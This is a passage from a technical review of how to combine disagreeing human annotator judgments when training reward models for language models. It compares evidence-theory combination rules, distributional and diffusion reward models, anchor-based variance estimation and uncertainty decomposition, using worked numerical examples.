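The last row covers model errors that some annotators missed or considered less serious. These are the clearest cases for treating judgments as evidence about a fact, and they make up at most a quarter of the disagreements. However, the researchers inferred the causes of the disagreements by reading the responses and did not ask the annotators for their reasons.

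Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, cite several earlier analyses that also attribute most disagreement to systematic causes instead of carelessness. To select examples of real disagreement for their own tests, they required at least two annotators to dissent from the majority, because a single dissent is more likely to be a mistake. These studies mostly used subjective tasks, so they do not show that error is rare when annotators check arithmetic or medical advice.

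### Answers that the frame leaves out

*Hidden Consensus* showed that forced comparisons can hide agreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with a format where the rater selects every reasonable option. They explain why developers cannot later recover the missing "both are acceptable" answers from forced choices.

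Suppose people who accept both emails click one at random when they have to choose. These three populations then produce the same clicks:

| Accept only the firm email | Accept only the conciliatory email | Accept both | Clicks for the firm email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 60% |

In the first population, either email would be unacceptable to many people. In the last, everyone accepts the firm email and 80% accept the conciliatory one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even with raters who never make mistakes, forced choices reveal the true proportions only if the task offers a separate option for every set of answers a rater might find reasonable. Adding a "both" option would therefore help here, unlike adding more annotators.

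Their case study used a set of online comments in which the available data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The data did not record how many of those raters would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer, so the researchers had to assume a percentage. Their assumption changed which of five AI judges best reproduced people's decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best when they assumed 20% or fewer, and Mistral Small did best at 30% and 40%.

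Letting annotators declare ties creates a difficulty, because they do so at different rates. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator never declared a tie and another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. Annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which the paper takes as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality.

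Mass functions alone cannot record that an annotator accepts both emails, because mass on {firm, conciliatory} represents ignorance. To record acceptance, the developer needs a different frame with four exclusive answers: only the firm email is acceptable, only the conciliatory one is, both are, or neither is. Two annotators who accept both emails but lean in opposite directions would then agree completely, whereas forced clicks would give them a conflict mass of 1.

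### Two people choosing a film

*Toward a Dempster-Shafer theory of concepts* (Frittella, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2019) applies Dempster's rule directly to preferences. In its example, Alice and Bob want to watch a film together, and each assigns masses to categories of films in a database. A category, or "formal concept", is a set of features together with all the films that share them. Two categories conflict only if no film belongs to both.

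| Situation | Alice | Bob | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No film suits both | 0.9 romantic comedy, 0.1 any film | 0.9 horror, 0.1 any film | 0.47 romantic comedy, 0.47 horror |
| Both would consider an action film | 0.9 romantic comedy, 0.1 action | 0.9 horror, 0.1 action | 1 action |
| One film is both a romantic comedy and an action film | 0.9 romantic comedy, 0.1 any film | 0.9 action, 0.1 any film | 0.81 that film, 0.09 each category |

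The conflict mass is 0.81 in the first row and 0 in the last, though Alice and Bob are equally insistent in both. The only important difference is whether the database contains a film that suits them both. The two emails may be similar. If the model can write a reply that is firm about the facts and conciliatory in tone, then "firm" and "conciliatory" overlap, and the annotators' conflict comes from the two responses they happened to see.

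Frittella and colleagues take the first result to mean that the database cannot accommodate both preferences. They are right, but the combined masses alone do not show this, because rescaling has removed the 0.81.

The middle row is Zadeh's example with 0.9 in place of 0.99, and here the result is reasonable. Alice has ruled out horror, Bob has ruled out romantic comedy, and both said they would consider an action film. If a zero is a real veto and the group must choose one option, Dempster's rule finds the option that nobody vetoed. The mass of 1 does not show whether they would enjoy the film or merely put up with it.

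Vetoes also work much better for two people than for a crowd. If each of a hundred annotators independently vetoed 5% of responses, a given response would have only a 0.6% chance of avoiding every veto.

### Shared background and uncertain reliability

Annotators who share a language, an education and a set of instructions are likely to share mistakes, so their judgments are not independent evidence about a fact. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of ρ, averaging $n$ annotators removes only as much error as averaging this many independent ones:

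$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between annotators, ten annotators provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand provide as much as 3.3. Recruiting more people from the same background therefore adds almost no evidence.

Developers sometimes deliberately make annotators' judgments less independent. Coyne reports that the researchers behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When selecting annotators, they also tended to reject people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Both practices make sense if the annotators are standing in for the designers. But if the annotators are meant to provide independent evidence, those who follow the same answer from the chat room are repeating one judgment, and the screening makes the group look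 more unanimous than the public is.

Even a short video can influence a whole group. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car that handled traffic well and another group a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed. A control group saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with the car driving faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Each group had 46 people after quality checks.

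Participants who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident in. The result still matters for choosing a combination rule because it suggests that a reported preference depends partly on a factual belief, in this case about what the car can do. Developers could correct that belief by showing annotators a fair sample of the model's behaviour, as Dandekar and colleagues recommend.

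If the target is a community's preferences and most of the community shares a taste, most people in a good sample should share it too. Shared background becomes a problem when the sample comes from only one part of the community.

Reliability is also hard to establish. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random answers from the same person. Most people were more consistent than chance, but the consistency scores formed a continuous range, with no separate group of bad annotators to remove. Discounting raters who disagree with the others might also remove some of the most careful work. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, the strictest raters gave average scores as low as 1.0 to 2.1, against 4.0 to 4.3 for the most lenient, and the strict raters wrote longer explanations that cited more evidence.

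### Insincere judgments

Borda count and geometric pooling can reward annotators who misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a policy she likes better by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows her to gain at most a small amount, ε. The definition covers an annotator who adopts false preferences before she sees the comparisons. It excludes later changes to individual labels, because these could also be honest corrections of random mistakes.

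Plain averaging is easy to exploit too. Suppose ten annotators state how often the assistant should write firm replies. Six want 60% and four want 30%, so their honest answers average 48%. If the six all claim to want 80%, the average rises to the 60% they actually want. Using the median would remove their incentive to exaggerate, since it is already 60% if everyone is honest and would overshoot to 80% if they exaggerated. However, the median would still be 60% even if the other four wanted no firm replies.

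The risk of inaccurate reports depends on the annotators' role. When annotators answer factual questions, developers can include some questions with known answers. When annotators stand in for the designers, the designers can check a sample themselves. But when annotators report their own preferences, there are no known answers to check against. Annotators with authority also have the strongest motive to exaggerate, because their reports decide the outcome.

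### One dataset with several roles

One objection is that a real dataset rarely has a single role. InstructGPT's annotators had to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that someone given that instruction could follow company policy, her own judgment or her community's standards. He calls the resulting mixture fragmentation and suggests that it may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If two of the six annotators who chose A were applying company policy, three were checking facts and one liked the style, the total of six does not measure any single thing.

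Some combinations of roles are coherent. Coyne compares them to a jury, whose verdict people may accept both because it tends to be right and because the court chose the jurors at random. But annotators cannot represent the public independently if the designers select them for agreement and overrule them when they differ. Developers who do this while advertising public input also risk seeming to give up responsibility they have kept.

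He proposes separating the dimensions of quality and collecting judgments on each in a way that suits it. Annotators should give evidence about a fact when judging the correct dose of a medicine, and about community standards when judging whether song lyrics are offensive. He would leave the model's general tone mostly to its designers, and let a representative group decide whether the model should take a position on a political controversy. Even helpfulness should be divided, because it includes both correctness and length.

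This would separate many of the causes in the *Diverging Preferences* table, where factual errors and disagreements about length contribute to the same vote. It works less well for the email, because the user has to send it and neither the designers nor the public has much claim to decide how firm it should be. A 6–4 split among annotators is at best weak evidence of what this user wants, and the model could ask the user instead.

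Collecting judgments on each dimension separately costs more, and developers who want a single reward still have to decide how to weight the dimensions. Coyne leaves this unresolved. He points out that any single reward already contains such weights, even if nobody chose them, and that annotators could have any of the same three roles in setting them: following the designers' priorities, giving evidence about the right balance, or deciding the balance themselves.

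## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

An ordinary reward model learns the same score gap from a six-to-four vote whether the four mildly disagree or strongly object. Some reward models instead predict a distribution of scores for each response. A divisive response can then have a wider spread than a bland one with the same average.

In *Diverging Preferences*, reward models that predict a distribution of scores were better than ordinary reward models at distinguishing response pairs that annotators disagreed on from those they agreed on. They scored 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

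### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that ordinary reward learning ranks responses by Borda count, proposed distributional preference learning in the same 2023 paper as a way to detect hidden context. It has two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each response a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. When an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

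$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of people prefer A. If A's standard deviation is 2, the prediction falls to 69%, although the means have not moved.

The categorical version divides probability among ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, so the distribution can have any shape, including several peaks. If $p_i(A)$ is the probability that A has the $i$th score, the loss is

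$$-\log\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i(A)\,p_j(B)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the $i$th score is higher than the $j$th, 1/2 if they are equal and 0 otherwise.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted the explained variance used in regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

The numerator is how much the mean score varies between responses. The extra term in the denominator is the variance of the scores for a single response, averaged over all responses. An $r^2$ of 1 means that the text of a response determines its score, and lower values mean that hidden context matters more.

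The first test of the method used artificial data. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at $a$. For options at 0.8 or above, half the population valued the option at $2a$ and half at 0, so the average was still $a$. The models correctly predicted a wide spread only for the options above 0.8.

Both losses treat the two scores as independent draws, as if one person had scored A and another had scored B, but the same annotator judges both. Suppose half the annotators love the firm email and half dislike it, but everyone prefers it to a slightly clumsier paraphrase. With independent draws, the paraphrase wins whenever its score comes from someone who loves firm emails and the original's score comes from someone who dislikes them, which happens a quarter of the time. The model would then predict that the original is preferred 75% of the time, when the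 preference is unanimous. To fit the data better, it has to narrow both spreads, which understates how much annotators disagree about firm emails.

### Helpful or harmless

The main test used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When a reward model is trained on both sets of choices, its input does not include which criterion the annotator used, so the criterion is hidden context.

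At first the models could infer which criterion had been used for labelling, because most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 and the human annotators used the same criterion, their labels matched 63% of the time, about as often as researchers and annotators agreed on the original data.

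With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions therefore detected the conflict without being given any information about it. The absolute values are harder to interpret, since 0.53 is the result for the combined data in one version and for the harmlessness data alone in the other. The categorical training also included a small bonus for spreading probability out, which may partly explain its lower values. A developer who found an $r^2$ of 0.53 on a new dataset would need a comparable dataset without the suspected conflict to know whether that was low.

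Siththaranjan and colleagues then collected 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. They scored each response by the mean of its distribution and by the 0.01-quantile, the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
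|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by 0.01-quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, by 0.01-quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the categorical version, using the low quantile cut harmful choices from 60 to 25 of the 187 pairs, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The fairer comparison is with the ordinary model trained on both sets, which made 47 harmful choices and was 2 points more accurate. The test involved no policy, so it shows which responses the reward model would favour, not what a trained chatbot would write.

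The low quantile works here because a response that gives harmful help scores well on one criterion and badly on the other, and a serious objection on grounds of harm should usually outweigh helpfulness. For matters of taste, the rule can favour response C over both emails because neither camp strongly objects to it, a drawback it shares with max–min objectives. The cut-off is also arbitrary. An objection from 2% of annotators determines a response's 0.01-quantile, while one from 0.5% has no effect.

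### What comparisons leave undetermined

In the mean-and-variance model, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1 predicts a 60% preference for A, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that comparisons cannot determine the scale, and that adding a constant to all the means also leaves the predictions unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the scaling problem because it fixes the amount of noise in advance.

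Because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could even be different for every prompt. If a prompt has just two responses, their spreads affect the vote share only through the sum $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$, so the votes can't show which response is the divisive one. A neural network may still predict sensible spreads by generalising from other prompts, but its predictions then depend on how it generalises.

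The proposed remedy is to add two "anchors", fixed thresholds of quality $\tau_1<\tau_2$. For each response, the model also learns from labels that show whether the response is above each threshold. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that it is, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$ be the corresponding points on the standard bell curve. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

$$\sigma=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+\sigma z_1$$

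With thresholds at −1 and 1, three responses might look like this:

| Response | Above the lower threshold | Above the upper threshold | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Y | 60% | 40% | 0 | 3.9 |
| Z | 51% | 49% | 0 | 40 |

The model would predict an even split for a comparison between any two of them, whatever their spreads. The anchors show that nearly everyone rates X near the middle, while some people rate Z high and others rate it low.

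In simulations with known true values, the anchored model recovered both the mean and the spread. Its proven error bound depends on the smaller of the two datasets, so many comparisons cannot make up for too few anchor labels.

Real preference datasets rarely include labels of this kind, so the researchers generated them with a reward model called Skywork and two versions of the language model DeepSeek-V4, Pro and Flash. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those models' scores. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. All the models in the table started from a Llama model with one billion parameters.

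| Training data | Bradley–Terry, vote shares | Bradley–Terry, majority | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | Pro anchors | Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

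Predicting a variance without anchors gave no consistent benefit. Skywork's anchors gave the best or joint-best result on all four datasets, though the lead was large only on MultiPref. Much of the gain may come from copying a better judge, since Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench. On a benchmark of people's own preferences, the best model with anchors beat the best model without them by at most 1.2 points.

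These tests also provide little evidence about disagreement. RewardBench has one right answer per question, and the researchers did not compare the predicted spreads on real data with the annotators' actual spread. Before training, they discarded every pair with a tied vote, which removed some of the clearest conflicts.

The anchor labels contain no disagreement, because a single model gives each response one fixed label. The theory assumes that a response near a threshold will be above it for some people and below it for others. In the experiments, a probability of 60% can only reflect the network's uncertainty in predicting the label from Skywork or DeepSeek. Human ratings could capture the disagreement if several annotators judged each response against both thresholds.

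### Two camps or one uncertain crowd

Even a correctly estimated variance cannot distinguish two opposed camps from one crowd with a range of opinions. Suppose annotators rate responses from 0 to 4:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| One crowd | 8% | 18% | 48% | 18% | 8% |

Both groups' ratings have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody in the first group gives a 2, while in the second group 2 is by far the most common rating. A bell curve fitted to either group would peak at 2.

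Anchors do not solve this. Response Z above looks like two camps, with only 2% of people between the thresholds, but the model represents it as an enormous spread around a middling score. If the split were exactly 50–50 with nobody in between, $z_1-z_2$ would be zero and the formula for σ would fail. Two thresholds are just enough to determine a bell curve, so they can't be used to test whether the opinions follow one. A third threshold would make that test possible.

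A distribution with several peaks can represent both groups correctly, but it is difficult to learn from comparisons alone. The categorical loss depends only on which of two scores is higher, so stretching the scale between the peaks does not change any prediction, and the distance between the groups is arbitrary. Ratings provide that distance if annotators use the scale in similar ways.

### Diffusion reward models

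Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, borrow a technique from image generation to predict distributions of any shape. They take a rating $r_0$ from the training data and mix it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so almost nothing of the rating remains at late steps. A small network learns to predict the noise from the noisy value, the step and a language model's representation of the prompt and response. To score a new response, the reward model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. It does this 32 times, and the 32 results form the predicted distribution.

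The predicted scores can form several peaks when similar responses in the training data received different ratings. Suppose half of them got 1 and half got 3. While the value is mostly noise, it could have come from either rating, so the network predicts something in between. Once some of the noise has gone, a value slightly above the middle is more likely to have come from a 3, so the next step moves it towards 3, while a value slightly below the middle moves towards 1. The random starting point therefore determines which peak a sample reaches.

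The main version learned from 569,000 examples rated on up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. It averaged 66.2 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for a single-score model trained on the same data.

Wang and colleagues also compared its predictions with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. They used three measures of the distance between distributions, and lower numbers are better on each. The Wasserstein distance, the easiest to interpret, is how far the ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. One baseline gave every response the same distribution, the overall frequency of each rating. The pointwise baseline predicted a single value for each response.

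| Attribute | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Same distribution for all | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness | Pointwise | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Same distribution for all | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness | Pointwise | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

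The diffusion model was closest to the human ratings of helpfulness on all three measures. For correctness, it was closest only on the Wasserstein distance, and the fixed distribution did slightly better on the other two.

Much of the remaining distance of 0.8 on a five-point scale may be sampling error, because HelpSteer2 has only three to five raters per response. Even a perfect model would be some distance from the observed ratings. If three people were drawn at random from the "one crowd" row above, their ratings would be about 0.67 away from the true distribution on average.

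The small number of raters also weakens the evidence that people's ratings have several peaks. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in 28.2% of the helpfulness ratings. If that means an unused rating lies between two used ones, three people drawn from the same one-peaked crowd would leave such a gap about 34% of the time. Some of the clusters are surely real, but the 28.2% figure is not enough to determine how many.

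The model predicted several peaks more often for responses that divided the raters:

| Human ratings of the response | Helpfulness: several peaks predicted | Correctness: several peaks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

Despite the clear trend, several predicted peaks are only weak evidence that raters disagreed about a particular response. About 43% of all responses had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart, compared with about 53% of responses with several predicted peaks. A developer who used the peaks to flag disagreement would therefore be wrong about nearly half of the flagged responses, although a few extra raters might have revealed disagreement on some of them.

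The default settings may also distort the shape of the distribution. When removing noise, the model compares its predictions with and without the text and multiplies the difference by 7. With a factor of 1, it would sample from the distribution it has learned. Wang and colleagues chose 7 because it ranked responses better (65.6 on RewardBench 2, against 57.6 for a factor of 1), but the setting that ranks responses best may not represent disagreement most accurately.

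A second version of the model learns from comparisons. Since these contain no ratings, Wang and colleagues assigned a target score of 0.5 to each chosen response and −0.5 to each rejected one. Two peaks in the predicted spread then indicate that similar responses sometimes win and sometimes lose, but not how strongly anyone felt, because a narrow win and an overwhelming one get the same targets.

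Several peaks do not prove that there are opposed camps either. If half the annotators are harsh and rate both emails 1, while the other half are lenient and rate both 3, each email has two peaks although nobody prefers one to the other. The peaks would be the same if half the annotators rated the firm email 3 and the conciliatory one 1, and the other half did the reverse. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the same people gave both emails a 3, which separate distributions for each response do not record. A separate reward function for each group would preserve this information.

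### Spread from scarce data and spread from disagreement

A reward model can also be uncertain because it has seen too little data. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty, and they call uncertainty from disagreement aleatoric uncertainty.

The usual way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models from different starting points and see how much their scores differ. The scores should differ more where data is scarce. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares these methods and finds that the reward model's size and the model it is initialized from affect the results most. It puts mean-and-variance models in a separate class, which measures noise in the preferences themselves. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction, since the distributions their models predict would still have a spread with unlimited data.

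A developer can measure both by training $K$ models that each predict a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2\;+\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the spread the models predict among people, and the second is how much the models' predictions differ from one another. This distinction roughly matches the one in the theory of evidence between mass on opposing answers and mass on the whole frame.

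The two kinds of spread should be handled differently. More labels help with an unfamiliar response, but they won't make people agree about a divisive one. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this idea to recognising emotions in photographs of faces. Its system defers a decision when people would disagree about the face and rejects images unlike those it was trained on. The paper argues that a single uncertainty score cannot support the choice between deferring and rejecting.

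Its results also show that the two measures overlap. The measure of expected disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with people's actual disagreement, and the measure of unfamiliarity had a correlation of 0.59. Faces that people find ambiguous also seem to be faces for which a model's predictions are uncertain, so a measure meant to capture one of these may partly capture the other.

Labels from individual annotators help to separate disagreement among annotators from uncertainty caused by scarce data. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which is not about reward models, predicted disagreement correlated at 0.785 with actual disagreement when the model trained on annotators' disagreement. Without those labels, the best correlation was 0.523. The estimate of uncertainty from scarce data hardly changed.

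Some predicted spreads measure uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. *Z-Reward* (2026), a reward model for generated images, predicts a probability for each score on a rubric, and its designers explicitly treat these probabilities as the model's own uncertainty between neighbouring scores. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, start from differences between annotators. They model an underlying reward for each answer together with how rationally people choose, and calculate confidence intervals for the rewards. These intervals show how precisely the data determine the reward, so they would be narrow for a large crowd even if it were evenly divided.

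### What reaches the policy

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response, so developers have to reduce the distribution to a single score. For each response, Wang and colleagues averaged the 32 samples and then averaged the 19 attributes. Their policy scored 74.8 on a chatbot benchmark, against 71.5 and 73.6 for policies trained with two single-score reward models. This suggests that the diffusion model's averages are good, but averaging discarded the information about peaks and spread before the policy was trained.

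Subtracting a penalty for spread keeps a little more of the information about the predicted spread. When choosing the best of several responses, Wang and colleagues tried the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, which improved accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.38 points. The anchored models gained more from being cautious. When they selected responses by a low quantile of the predicted scores, a separate reward model gave the selected responses higher scores. But that reward model also produces a single score, so it cannot show whether the selected responses divided people less.

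Each reduction loses something different. The two groups in the ratings table show this:

| Number used as the reward | Two camps | One crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.01-quantile | 1 | 0 |

The first two rewards are the same for both groups. The low quantile is higher for the response that splits people into camps, because 8% of the undivided group gave the other response the lowest rating. A developer who used the low quantile to avoid divisive responses would end up favouring one here.

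Mixing the two sources of spread also loses information. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses several models to measure uncertainty from scarce data and repeated ratings to measure disagreement, but then combines both into one adjusted score. A low score might then mean that the response is bad, unfamiliar or controversial. The method assumes that high uncertainty signals a misspecified reward. That is reasonable for an unfamiliar response, but a reward can be correctly specified even when people disagree about the response.

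The distribution is more useful if the developer keeps it alongside the reward and uses it to decide when not to trust the ranking. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases in which their model was least sure which response was better, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1% in comparing responses for helpfulness. On questions with checkable answers, it rose by an average of 2.8 points.

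Their measure of doubt for a comparison is highest when each response is equally likely to outscore the other, which is true both when annotators are indifferent and when they disagree. To tell these cases apart, the developer also has to look at the width and shape of both score distributions.

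## Experiments with evidence-theory rules on crowds, neural networks and AI judges

Researchers have tested several evidence-theory rules on real crowds, image classifiers and language models. Nearly all of these tests use questions with a correct answer, such as which bird a photograph shows, so they measure how well a rule finds the right answer more than how faithfully it represents disagreement.

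### A rule for large crowds

With a crowd, Dempster's rule can fail because of rounding. As sources accumulate, κ approaches 1, and a computer eventually rounds it to exactly 1, which leaves nothing to rescale. In simulations reported in *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (Zhou, Martin and Pan, 2017), this happened once the smaller of two opposing camps had more than 20 members.

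Their alternative groups similar opinions before combining them. In its simplest form, each source supports one set of answers and leaves the rest of its mass on the frame. The rule then has four steps:

1. Put all the sources that support the same set into one group.
2. Multiply the masses within each group. Members of a group cannot conflict, so their support accumulates.
3. Discount each group's result by the group's share of all the sources.
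4. Multiply the groups' results together and leave any conflict on the empty set.

Zhou and colleagues' main example can be restated with the two emails. Five annotators lean slightly towards the conciliatory email, with masses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, while a sixth puts 0.9 on the firm one. The five masses combine to 0.64. Discounting multiplies this by 5/6, giving 0.53, and multiplies the sixth annotator's 0.9 by 1/6, giving 0.15.

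| Rule | Conciliatory (five hesitant) | Firm (one confident) | Whole frame | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0 |
| PCR6 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Cautious, without rescaling | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Averaging | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Large-crowd rule | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Zhou and colleagues prefer the last row because it follows the majority. They assume that most sources are reliable and that the sixth, which contradicts all the others, is not. If the sixth annotator is the only one who knows the user's office, the rule overrides the best-informed person. Zhou and colleagues warn of a similar problem with sensors. If two of three sensors share a design and the same interference disables both, the faulty pair outvotes the working sensor.

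The rule becomes much simpler with a large crowd. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators supports A and the rest support B. Each camp's combined mass approaches 1, discounting reduces it to $p$ or $1-p$, and the last step gives

$$m(A)=p^2,\qquad m(B)=(1-p)^2,\qquad m(\varnothing)=m(\Theta)=p(1-p)$$

A 60–40 split therefore gives 0.36 to A, 0.16 to B and 0.24 to conflict, whether there are a hundred annotators or a million. Unlike κ, the conflict does not approach 1 as annotators are added, and it falls to about 0.05 for a 95–5 split. But all four masses depend only on the vote share, which averaging would give directly. Rescaling A and B to sum to 1 also turns 60–40 into 69–31. The rule hides hesitation too, because if a hundred annotators each put only 0.6 on the same email, their combined mass is almost 1.

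### Naming birds

Thierry, Hoarau and colleagues (2022), in *Real bird dataset with imprecise and uncertain values*, built an interface that collects the data needed to build a mass function. Contributors in France looked at a photograph, chose from a list of species and rated their certainty on a seven-point scale. In four of the six campaigns, they could select several species. If someone selected both crow and raven and marked "certain", the sixth point on the scale, the answer became a mass of 5/6 on {crow, raven} and 1/6 on the whole list.

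In the campaigns that allowed contributors to name more than one bird, between 45% and 58% of answers did so, and those answers contained two names on average. In one campaign, contributors gave a single name and marked it "totally certain" 186 times, and they were right 91% of the time. The scale turns such an answer into a mass of 1, which under Dempster's rule excludes every other species, so one confident mistake could overrule any number of correct answers.

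Discounting prevents this. *Estimation of the qualification and behavior of a contributor* (Thierry, Martin and colleagues, 2023) kept 0.9 of each contributor's mass and moved the rest to the frame. It then compared Dempster's rule, the large-crowd rule and averaging on five of the campaigns, each with 50 photographs and 50 to 100 contributors, by drawing random crowds of different sizes and counting how many birds each method named correctly.

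They also tested two methods that estimate how good each contributor is. Their own method, MONITOR, sorts people into four profiles based on precision, certainty, response time and consistency on repeated questions, then discounts each person's answers according to their profile before averaging. Expectation–maximisation, an older statistical method, alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each person's pattern of errors. It needs the same list of species for every photograph, so they could not use it on the first two campaigns. They plotted accuracy as curves, and the table ranks the methods.

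| Campaign | Best of the three rules | Comparison with majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Five names, different each time; one answer | Dempster | Averaging and MONITOR did better |
| Five names, different each time; several answers allowed | Averaging | Averaging and MONITOR did better |
| Same ten names; one answer | Large-crowd rule | MONITOR and expectation–maximisation did better |
| Same ten names; several answers allowed | Averaging | Averaging did better; MONITOR and expectation–maximisation did worse |
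| Same ten names; several answers, with a chance to revise | Averaging | All did better, led by MONITOR and expectation–maximisation |

Averaging was the best rule wherever contributors could name several birds. A likely reason is that people mistake ravens for crows because the two look alike, so their answers are not independent evidence.

The fourth row shows the risk of estimating reliability badly. MONITOR assigned the right profile to only 54% of contributors in that campaign, and weighting people by these profiles did worse than weighting everyone equally. A developer working with preferences could not detect this error.

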